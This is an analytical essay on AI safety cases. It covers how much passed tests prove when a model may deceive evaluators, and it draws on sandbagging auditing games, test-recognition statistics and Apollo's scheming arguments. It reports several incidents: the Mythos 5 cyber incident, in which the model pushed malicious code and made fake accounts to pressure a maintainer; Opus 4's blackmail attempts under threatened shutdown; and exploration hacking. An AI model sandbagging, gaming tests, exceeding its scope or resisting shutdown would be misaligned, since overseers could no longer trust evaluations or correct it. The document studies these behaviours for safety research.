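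Anthropic tries not to reward or penalize a model's written reasoning, since doing so might teach the model to produce reasoning that looks good to evaluators. But a technical error let the reward code see this reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic was unsure how much this had affected the model. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company should have reworked its development process after noticing an earlier case.

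Anthropic judged there was a low risk that contamination or overfitting had distorted its alignment tests. Its partly redacted public explanation describes precautions but gives no estimate of *q* and no comparison with rewritten tests, though Anthropic made such a comparison for CharXiv. The precautions make deliberate or careless training on the tests unlikely but give less assurance about paraphrases, which canary strings don't catch.

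## Granting that the model deceives its evaluators

A developer can concede hidden capability by raising *c*, and memorization by discounting part of a test. Deception is the hardest assumption to concede because a competent deceiver produces the same reassuring evidence as a safe model, so collecting more of that evidence doesn't help much.

The release formula also omits harm that a deceptive model might attempt by itself, because it counts only attempts by people. If the model only hides its skills, the developer can set *c* to 1 and rely on the safeguards. With *c* at 1 and *m* at 0.05, vetted release can tolerate 20 serious attempts a year, and the developer estimates that customers make 5. A model that works on thousands of tasks a day could make the other 15 in a morning.

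### What a passed test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is deceptive after it passes a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time and a deceptive one passes 90% of the time. After a pass, the probability of deception is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.09 / 0.945 ≈ 9.5%.

So the pass has barely lowered the reviewer's suspicion, whereas a failure would raise it to about 18%. Ten passes would lower it to about 6% if the tests were independent, but a model that can fool its evaluators on one test can probably fool them on similar ones.

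The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06, and a test with a ratio of 1 would provide no evidence. To measure how often deceptive models pass, researchers have started building models that they know to be deceptive.

### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had a red team prepare five models and a blue team work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team made its sandbaggers by password-locking them, or training them to do badly unless the input contained a particular trigger. The researchers could confirm that the ability was still there by supplying the trigger. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to cause false alarms.

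| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's suspicion without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made it imitate a much smaller model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made it underperform only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No sandbagging; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No sandbagging; switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No sandbagging; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

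The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified only one model correctly and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules rewarded confident answers. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weak model because the red team had trained it on a weak model's outputs. Yew actually was weak, but the blue team expected more from a model its size and thought its failures were deliberate. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability sometimes improved the honest models more than they improved Cedar.

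Probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

In the next phase, the blue team had 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It fine-tuned a suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose by roughly the amount it had been hiding. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew or try this on Oak's hacking exercises. It judged two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Later analysis found that the training would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

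Oak's password raises that score by only 13 points, so the training must do more than undo the sandbagging. The training also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, though Baobab was not sandbagging. Training is therefore an unreliable way to detect sandbagging. This matters less for a release decision, because the developer needs to know how capable the model is, and it is safe to overestimate that somewhat. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging, without first proving that it is there.

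### How closely trained sandbaggers resemble real ones

The auditing game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice round, so Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rate. Both sandbaggers in the main round came from the same original model.

A password-locked model is a good stand-in for one whose developer deliberately trained it to fool inspectors, but a poorer one for a model that chooses to underperform because of goals it picked up in training. Such a model might be easier to catch, because it may have to reason about its plan in writing, whereas Cedar and Oak underperformed without any reasoning for the blue team to read. Or it might be harder to unlock, because it could adapt to whatever the testers tried. One demonstration was enough to undo trained underperformance, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for a model that underperforms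 because of its own goals.

The demonstrations can also be hard to obtain, because a developer testing its most capable model has no stronger model to supply correct solutions. People can write them for tasks they know how to do, but the most worrying tasks may be ones that nobody has done.

Some tasks have no answer key. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes models trained to report software flaws that are easy to find and withhold ones that are hard to find. A reviewer who doesn't already know about a flaw can't tell whether the model withheld it or missed it.

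Another approach is based on a test that neuropsychologists use to catch patients who fake memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, and it didn't work. The models tended to favor an answer position, such as always choosing the same letter, instead of avoiding correct answers. That pattern is itself a clue, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concedes that a more sophisticated sandbagger could imitate both an honest model's score and its spread of answers.

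Methods that look inside the model may be harder to defeat. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measured which attention heads, the components that move information between words, were active together when a model answered 400 questions honestly and when it sandbagged. In all four models tested, heads that normally work as a group became less connected during sandbagging. Switching off the heads with the largest changes recovered part of the hidden performance, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly.

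However, the change in connectivity was small, and the method starts by comparing the honest model with the sandbagging one. An evaluator who could get honest answers from a suspected model wouldn't need the method. The sandbagging also came from prompts or password-locking, as in nearly all this research.

Researchers have few natural examples of models deceiving their evaluators. OpenAI's o3 failed a chemistry test on purpose, but in an experiment that gave it a reason to. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 open-weight models would hide bad behavior when they suspected oversight. None did so reliably. They either declined to misbehave or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were in a test. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but it doesn't cover the strongest closed ones, and a model that was good at hiding would have produced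 the same result.

### When the model recognizes the test

A deceptive model only has to recognize tests and behave well in them, without planning each lie. Suppose it always passes when it recognizes a test and passes 40% of the time otherwise. As before, safe models pass 95% of the time, and the reviewer starts by assuming a 10% chance that the model is unsafe.

| How often the deceptive model recognizes the test | How often it passes | Suspicion after a pass |
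|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 4.5% |
| Half the time | 70% | 7.6% |
| 90% of the time | 94% | 9.9% |
| Always | 100% | 10.5% |

As models get better at recognizing the test, it loses its value even though nobody has changed it. In the last row, a pass slightly raises the suspicion that the model is unsafe, because safe models sometimes fail.

This problem has appeared in tests of recent models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world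 harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated people who were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute's researchers did not yet know how far the model believed this. If it did, the attack is arguably weak evidence of how the model would treat real people.

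In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse by replaying the incident with simulated tools. They took Mythos 5's summary of its work so far, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But even after 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

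The model also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning", and they advise evaluators to take bad behavior seriously even if the model says that its surroundings are simulated.

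Good behavior is harder to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges that let them attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate was 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's later models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test.

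Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

Even measuring recognition is difficult. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The 2% figure may miss suspicions that the model didn't write down, while the 45% figure may include guesses it made only because it was asked. Using 45% instead of 2% in the table above would raise the suspicion after a pass from about 4.6% to 7.3%.

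One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built scenarios that models could not reliably tell apart from real use. In such tests, three Anthropic models showed no sign of sabotaging research. But UK AISI cautions that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of succeeding. Such a model could pass even a perfectly realistic test if the test offered no good opportunity for sabotage.

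Haroen and colleagues tried the opposite approach. They let the model recognize the test but trained it on invented documents saying that, in certain circumstances, nobody was monitoring it. They started with models instructed to pursue a hidden goal only when unobserved. In one test, the model acted as a sales assistant. When a memo said that monitoring was off, it did not tell the customer about a product's drawbacks in 11% of runs before the training and 90% afterwards. In a set of coding tasks, cheating without monitoring rose from 16% to 58%, while the model never cheated in 100 monitored attempts.

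Training a model on invented documents is a promising way to expose a deceptive model that recognizes ordinary traps, but it can also change the model being tested. In another set of coding tasks, cheating rose from 3% to 32% even when the model was told that monitoring was on. Some of the documents had no significant effect, so a model that stays honest after this training may not have believed them.

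### Apollo Research's five arguments

A developer that can't rule out deception may still be able to argue that it won't end in catastrophe. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, work led by the evaluation company Apollo Research, set out arguments of this kind. By scheming they mean that an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

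P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it does).

If these factors were 50%, 10% and 5%, for instance, the risk would be 0.25%. Balesni and colleagues warn that any real figures would very likely be badly calibrated, and they use the formula mainly to show which factor each argument is meant to lower.

| Argument | Factor it lowers | What it still assumes |
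|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | Can scheme | Tests measure the reasoning that scheming needs, and testers bring out the model's full ability |
| Harm inability | Catastrophe, if it schemes | Tests cover the relevant ways to cause harm, and testers bring out the model's full ability |
| Harm control | Catastrophe, if it schemes | The red team is better than the model at defeating the restrictions, which stay effective throughout use |
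| Alignment via evaluation | Will scheme | Tests cover enough tempting situations, and monitoring reliably detects faking |
| Alignment via training | Will scheme | Researchers have checked most of the conditions that could produce scheming, and finding none means a low risk |

Balesni and colleagues use the two alignment arguments only as support because they considered the underlying science too immature. Researchers who work on control assume that the model is hostile and test whether restrictions outside it would still prevent harm. But even the control argument, like both inability arguments, relies on evidence that the model did not deliberately underperform on its capability tests. If a developer concedes that the model's deception could be unlimited, it can no longer use that evidence for any of these three arguments.

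Balesni and colleagues consider several ways to restore it. The developer could argue that the model isn't able to sandbag, but it can't show this with tests that the model might have sandbagged. The developer could also monitor the model's written reasoning for plans to underperform, as long as the model can't disguise those plans or form them without writing them down. Motivated reasoning is also a problem for this kind of monitoring. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a separate incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

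The developer could also fine-tune the model on correct solutions, as in the auditing game. This assumes that the model can't resist the training and that the solutions are at least as good as the best ones it is withholding. As in the cyber template, the solutions must also suit the model's own way of solving problems.

Finally, the developer could test a series of increasingly capable models and investigate any that scores no better than its predecessor. If the ability being tested normally improves smoothly, this would expose a model that suddenly starts to sandbag, but not one that holds back just enough to stay on the trend.

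### An error bound from debate

The evidence in those arguments comes mostly from tests of a finished model. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to get assurance from training instead. Two AI systems debate a question, a human judges the debate, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy, because each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims. The sketch imagines a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company, and makes four claims:

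1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The bound on errors holds only if the model doesn't deliberately underperform in training. A debater might never try a strong counterargument that it doesn't want humans to learn. Training can only reward what a model tries, so it would never teach the debater to use that counterargument. Researchers call this exploration hacking. It makes the first claim false, and the bound in the second no longer applies, even if the debaters' measured performance is good.

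Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and that new methods for looking inside models will probably be necessary. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence it was already playing near its best. They think it helps that developers would only have to show that the model isn't giving up large rewards, which is easier to define than scheming. But the problem may be harder to fix than Cedar's sandbagging, because the blue team had a correct solution to train on, and here it's possible that nobody knows which argument the debater is avoiding.

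The fourth claim is necessary because a bound on the error rate doesn't limit which answers are wrong. With ε at 1%, 10,000 answers could include 100 false ones, and a deceptive model could save them for the questions that matter most. The sketch therefore requires a setting in which no small group of decisions can do much damage. Let ρ be the most that one bad decision can cost, and *k* the delay before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over *T* decisions then grows at most in proportion to

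ρ*k*√*T*.

Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this bound, so the average loss per decision falls over time. But if a single decision could be catastrophic, ρ is so large that the bound is not reassuring.

### Greenblatt's 3%

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has estimated how much evidence of safety would be enough for an AI that outperforms the best human experts at intellectual work. His target is an existential risk of at most 0.25% over the lifetime of an AI company. He thinks that scheming is fairly likely by default. If the model's design, its behavior and experiments on deliberately deceptive models all looked favorable, he could imagine lowering the probability of scheming to about 3%, and he gives this perhaps a 15% chance. By his calculation, the company would then still need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13 to 1 in favor of safety.

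The figure of 13 is slightly too high, though not by enough to matter. Odds of 3 to 97 are about 0.0309, and a probability of 0.25% corresponds to odds of about 0.00251, so the ratio is 12.3. If safe models pass a test 95% of the time, a single pass provides that much evidence only if deceptive models pass less than 8% of the time. With the 95% and 90% pass rates used earlier, the model would have to pass 47 independent tests.

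The calculation treats every case of scheming as an existential catastrophe. If only half of them ended in catastrophe, a ratio of about 6 to 1 would be enough. Greenblatt allows for this in part, since his 13 to 1 can include an argument that the AI could do no harm even if it schemed. But there are also dangers other than scheming. If theft of the model and misuse by insiders took up half of the permitted 0.25%, the company would need a ratio of about 25 to 1.

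Critics could also dispute the starting point. Someone who thinks scheming is a quarter as likely would start from 0.75% and need a ratio of only 3. Greenblatt replies that even experts two to four times as optimistic as he is wouldn't expect to confidently rule out scheming. Critics could dispute the limit too. Greenblatt has some sympathy for a limit of 1%, which would also reduce the required ratio to about 3. He considers a case for 5% more feasible, although companies would still struggle to secure the model against theft.

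A more hopeful reply is to combine arguments. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Three arguments with a ratio of 2.3 each would have a combined ratio of about 12, which is nearly enough. But we can multiply the ratios only if the arguments fail for different reasons, and most of those that Balesni and colleagues describe would fail together if the model had sandbagged its tests.

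Greenblatt thinks that even if a company can't show that its system is safe, it probably shouldn't pause alone if it is more responsible than its rivals, because it could use its own AI to reduce the risk from theirs.

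## When granting one assumption weakens the rest of the argument

A developer that concedes one of the critic's assumptions may keep using evidence that is valid only if the assumption is false. For example, conceding deception undermines most of the arguments against scheming.

The a fortiori argument for vetted release can fail for the same reason. It grants that every attempt that gets through succeeds (*c* = 1) but keeps the safeguards' miss rate *m* at 0.05. If a model that capable also helped attackers get past its safeguards, raising *m* to 0.5, harm would rise from 0.25 to 2.5 units a year, above the limit of 1.

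### Deleting evidence after a concession

To catch this mistake, the developer can list the premises of its safety case and the assumptions each piece of evidence depends on. It then removes whatever the concession undermines and checks whether the rest still justifies release. Suppose its case for vetted release has four pieces of evidence. One is a set of tests of a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model.

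| Evidence | If the model has hidden abilities | If the model recognizes tests | If the model memorized the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores on capability tests | Delete | Delete | Keep |
| Tests of the model's refusals | Repeat with better-equipped attackers | Delete | Discount |
| Tests of the filter | Repeat with better-equipped attackers | Keep | Keep |
| Audits of customer screening | Keep | Keep | Keep |

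If we grant that models memorized test material, their low capability scores still support the argument, because memorization would have raised those scores. The filter tests still support it only if nobody trained the filter on the same attacks.

Say the filter misses 30% of attacks and the model refuses five-sixths of those, which gives the overall miss rate of 5%. If the developer grants that the model refused only because it recognized the tests, *m* rises to 0.3. With *c* at 1, vetted release then causes 1.5 units of harm and fails. The developer could respond by screening customers more strictly. If that cut serious attempts from 5 to 3 a year, the harm would fall to 0.9 units, and this argument wouldn't depend on how the model behaved in tests.

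The procedure can't find a dependence that nobody has written down. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe a safety case format in which each step of the argument can have a "sideclaim" that records the conditions it needs, such as the independence of two tests. They find that these conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt. A developer that has recorded them can check which ones a concession contradicts.

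### Two lines of argument

Developers can also offer a second line of argument in case the first fails. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, but if a shared cause always makes them fail together, both fail 10% of the time.

A partly shared cause does much of the same damage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model deceives its testers, which would defeat both lines, and otherwise a separate 5.3% chance that each line fails. Each line still fails 10% of the time, but both fail together 5.3% of the time instead of 1%. If the developer concedes that the model deceives its testers, it can no longer rely on either line.

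Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts left by two lines of evidence when the lines are independent. When the lines may overlap, a cautious assessor can claim only as much confidence as the stronger line gives. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and analyzing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two lines are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the lines are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%.

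That seems too low if only independence is in doubt, because the testing alone gives 95%. Averaging over the two possibilities (99.5% if the lines are independent, 95% if they overlap completely) gives about 99%. The lower figure makes more sense if the lines are dependent for a reason that also discredits the testing, as might happen with a deceptive model.

### When good news lowers confidence

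Safety engineers call an argument with several lines of reasoning "multi-legged". A British defense standard once suggested using one leg based on logical proof and another based on statistical testing. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works out how much confidence a second leg adds in a simplified case.

Engineers use two kinds of evidence, called legs, to argue that a software safety system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. In the testing leg, they run the system thousands of times and use an "oracle" to check whether each result is correct. In the verification leg, they prove that the software matches its specification. The oracle may miss failures, and the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Wright built a probability model of how these doubts affect each other, assuming that both legs had succeeded.

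The second leg usually helped. In one example, each leg alone left 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%.

How much the second leg helps can depend almost entirely on whether the two checks go wrong in the same cases. In another example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is always right in those cases, the final doubt is 0.022%. If it is always wrong in those cases, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as high.

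In one of the stranger results, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure. A broken oracle would also produce a perfect record, so the expert's probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the claim falls because the expert believes that a broken oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a worse system.

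A second success can also lower confidence. In another example, an expert starts with 80% confidence. Verification alone would raise it to 96.6%, and testing alone to 99.96%, but both together raise it to only 96.7%. An expert who already has the test results therefore becomes less confident when verification also succeeds. This happens because Littlewood and Wright assumed that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, so the pass raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

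Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and they admit that some of the numbers look unrealistic and that their pessimistic assumptions about broken checks may exaggerate the effect. Still, the effect is easy to reproduce in an AI test. Suppose a developer is sure that about 5% of attacks get past its safeguards, and allows a 1% chance that its grading program is broken and records every attack as blocked. If the program then records all of 100 attacks as blocked, the chance that it is broken rises to 63%. A developer that was less sure of the 5% would have less reason to suspect the grader, but should still check it.

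### The worst belief that fits what an expert will say

Littlewood and Wright's model needs twelve numbers from the expert, and few experts could supply them. Regulators of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain had much less information in the early 1990s. The original target for its software protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in that figure. After a review of the wider safety case, regulators accepted a target of one in 1,000. At one stage, some people seem to have argued that because they were reasonably confident the system met the stricter target, they could treat it as certain to meet the weaker one.

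Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, examined when such reasoning is justified. An expert says only that there is a probability of 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts the rate at exactly *y* with probability 1 − *x*, and at 1 (certain failure) with probability *x*. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

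(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is very demanding. An expert who believes the rate is one in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that belief to claim a rate of one in 1,000.

Successful tests lower the failure rate an expert can claim. An expert who is 99% confident that the rate is at most 0.0005 can claim only 0.0105 before testing, but 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. More successful tests can't bring the claim below 0.0005, because the most pessimistic belief never puts the rate any lower. An expert who thinks the system might be perfect can claim a lower rate.

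This method became known as conservative Bayesian inference, and researchers including Lorenzo Strigini and Xingyu Zhao have developed it further. The analyst considers every starting belief that fits what the expert has stated, updates each one on the test results, and reports the worst answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates the method to robust Bayesian analysis, which studies how far conclusions change when the starting beliefs do. The pessimistic belief need not be the assessor's own, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, and in that respect it resembles a concession.

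In the release example, a developer might be 80% confident that *m* is at most 0.05 and unwilling to say more. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this has an average *m* of 0.24, so with *c* at 1, the expected harm from vetted release is 1.2 units. If the safeguards then block ten out of ten new attacks, the highest possible average *m* falls to about 0.058 and the expected harm to 0.29 units.

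Ten tests have this much effect only if they resemble real attacks and the developer grades them correctly. If the developer concedes that the model recognizes tests, it must discard all ten results, and the expected harm goes back to 1.2.

Which belief is worst also depends on the measure being calculated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that reusing the worst belief for one measure to calculate another leads to unjustified optimism. After the ten blocked attacks, the belief that gives the highest average *m* assumes that if *m* isn't 0.05, it is about 0.14. Vetted release stays within the limit at either value, so the chance of exceeding it appears to be zero. Another belief that fits the developer's statement just as well puts the higher value slightly above 0.2, which makes the chance about 4.3%.

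### Piling up caution

A developer that worries about hidden dependence might choose a cautious value for every number, but the combined estimate can be much more cautious than intended. For example, a risk might be the product of three independent factors, each lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and all equally spread. If an analyst sets each factor at its 95th percentile, each is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle on the logarithmic scale. Those distances add up to 4.935, but the standard deviation of the product on that scale is only √3 times that of one factor. The estimate is therefore 4.935/√3 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations above the middle, near the 99.8th percentile. The analyst may have wanted a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk, but the actual chance is about 1 in 450.

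American environmental regulators have argued about this for decades. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) criticized how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks. For some estimates, the EPA assumed a person spends a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot. It also used data from the most sensitive animals and counted benign tumors as well as malignant ones. If a risk is the product of five factors and an analyst doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high, though no single choice looks extreme.

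Regulators could still rank risks correctly if they exaggerated them all equally, but they exaggerate most where they know least. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B. If regulators overestimate A by a factor of 2 and B by a factor of 10, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. They may then ban B, and people may switch to A.

A similar distortion affected the 1985 debate over removing lead from gasoline. Critics feared that removing it would increase benzene, a carcinogen. The EPA estimated benzene's effects by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than the public's. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had documented near then-current levels, and its estimate of deaths left out women and nonwhite men. The benefits of removing lead were so large that the distortion didn't change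 the decision.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected value of each risk. In their example, chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people a year, while chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. Someone who looks only at the worst case picks A as the safer chemical, but B's expected risk is half of A's.

### Replies to the critics of caution

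In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, the risk analyst Adam Finkel (1989) agreed that multiplying several cautious estimates makes the result unlikely to be too low, but argued that it may still be reasonable because many environmental risks have a few extremely high values that pull up the average. In a sample of Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per liter, though only about a fifth of the homes exceeded it. The EPA's estimates also left out some dangers, such as chemicals inhaled while showering. For the roughly two dozen substances with good data on both animals and people, one group found that cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well with the observed risk to people.

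Finkel (1994) extended the point about averages in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. If a factor is uncertain enough, its average can equal or exceed its 95th percentile. Setting every factor at the 95th percentile would then not overstate the expected risk.

This is correct, but only when the uncertainty is very large. In the example with three lognormal factors, if one standard deviation multiplies or divides a factor by 2, the cautious estimate is about 15 times the expected value. If it multiplies or divides by 10, the estimate is about 30 times the expected value. The two are equal only when one standard deviation multiplies or divides by about 27. In an AI release, the number of people harmed by a successful attack might be that uncertain, but *c* and *m* can't have such long tails because they can't exceed 1.

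Other members of the committee that published Finkel's 1994 essay responded to it in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious assumptions where specific data are missing, but objected to requiring that any replacement be cautious too. They feared that a stricter test for new science would discourage research like the measurements that had lowered the upper estimate of formaldehyde's risk at one concentration from 0.016 to 0.00033. They also wanted decision-makers to see a range of possible risks and their probabilities, because if scientists supply a single cautious number, whoever chooses the assumptions also determines the policy.

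Finkel also wanted analysts to describe the uncertainty fully, so the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Neither side showed that caution always makes people safer or always makes them less safe. The National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* concludes that conservatism is protective under some reasonable assumptions and not under others.

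### Too much caution in a release decision

A very cautious developer might set *c* to 1, multiply *m* by four and double the number of serious attempts. Vetted release would then cause 10 × 1 × 0.2 = 2 units of harm, which is above the limit of 1. No single change would raise the harm above 0.25 units, and no two would raise it above the limit. Reviewers who see only the total can't tell whether to ask for better screening, better safeguards or more capability tests. They could tell if the developer reported the harm with each change made alone, then with the changes added one at a time.

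Caution about a new model can also leave people using a more harmful old one. Suppose long experience shows that an older model causes 0.3 units of harm a year. The new one has better safeguards but might have hidden abilities, so it has a 95% chance of causing 0.05 units a year and a 5% chance of causing 2.5. Its expected harm is about 0.17 units a year. A developer that compares only the worst cases keeps the older model and accepts about 1.7 times the expected harm.

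It may have a good reason to do so if it treats 1 unit as a limit it must never exceed, or if the worst outcome would be irreversible. Nichols and Zeckhauser were very skeptical that many deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate ones. But they thought anyone who disagrees should say so openly when making the decision, without changing the risk estimate. The developer can do this by reporting both the expected harm of 0.17 units and the 5% chance of 2.5, then explaining why that chance is too high to accept.

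## How far Anthropic's risk reports survive these assumptions

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions, such as tampering with safety research or copying themselves to an outside server. In the release example, the danger was people misusing the model. The reports are a useful test case because Anthropic asks in them whether deception could have distorted its evidence, and because METR has published long reviews of two of them.

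### Three claims about Claude Opus 4

In October, Anthropic (2025) finished its first risk report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4. Its policy didn't yet require such a report, but would once a model passed a certain capability threshold. Anthropic released the pilot with an internal review and a review by METR. In the pilot, Anthropic made three claims and, after each one, explained why it doubted that deception had distorted the evidence.

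| Claim about Opus 4 | Main evidence | Why Anthropic doubted deception |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable on complex tasks | Obvious errors in tests and everyday use | Training pushed hard for reliability, and models had improved gradually |
| It can't reliably hide complex plans | Three tests of sabotage skills, and experience with earlier models | It would have had to recognize the tests without reasoning about them in writing |
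| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | An audit with well over a dozen kinds of test, and monitoring | It would have had to hide its goals in hundreds of simulated settings |

In one sabotage test, the model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing the side task. When Opus 4 could reason in writing first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic wasn't highly confident in its elicitation, though, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve the model's performance.

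The audit found that in extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. It nearly always described such actions openly. Anthropic argued that if the model had also been making subtle attempts, some would have been only moderately subtle, and testers would have caught those, but the testers found none. This argument is good if the model's skill at hiding varies from one attempt to the next, but not if the model acts only when it is sure of getting away with it.

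### How the claims support one another

The claim about reliability depends least on the others. To dismiss the evidence for it, a critic has to suppose that Opus 4 hid its ability from training meant to improve that ability, and that it started doing so right after a series of models with genuine limitations. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepts the claim but not all of Anthropic's reasoning. It notes that the training might have rewarded reliability mainly on short tasks. Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by looking weak, because it would get less important work. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers while it waited for a better opportunity.

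METR conceded that very expensive scaffolding, such as software that takes a vote among 1,000 answers, might bring out hidden ability in Opus 4 and let it do hour-long programming tasks reliably. But it expected sabotage to require far more general ability than that.

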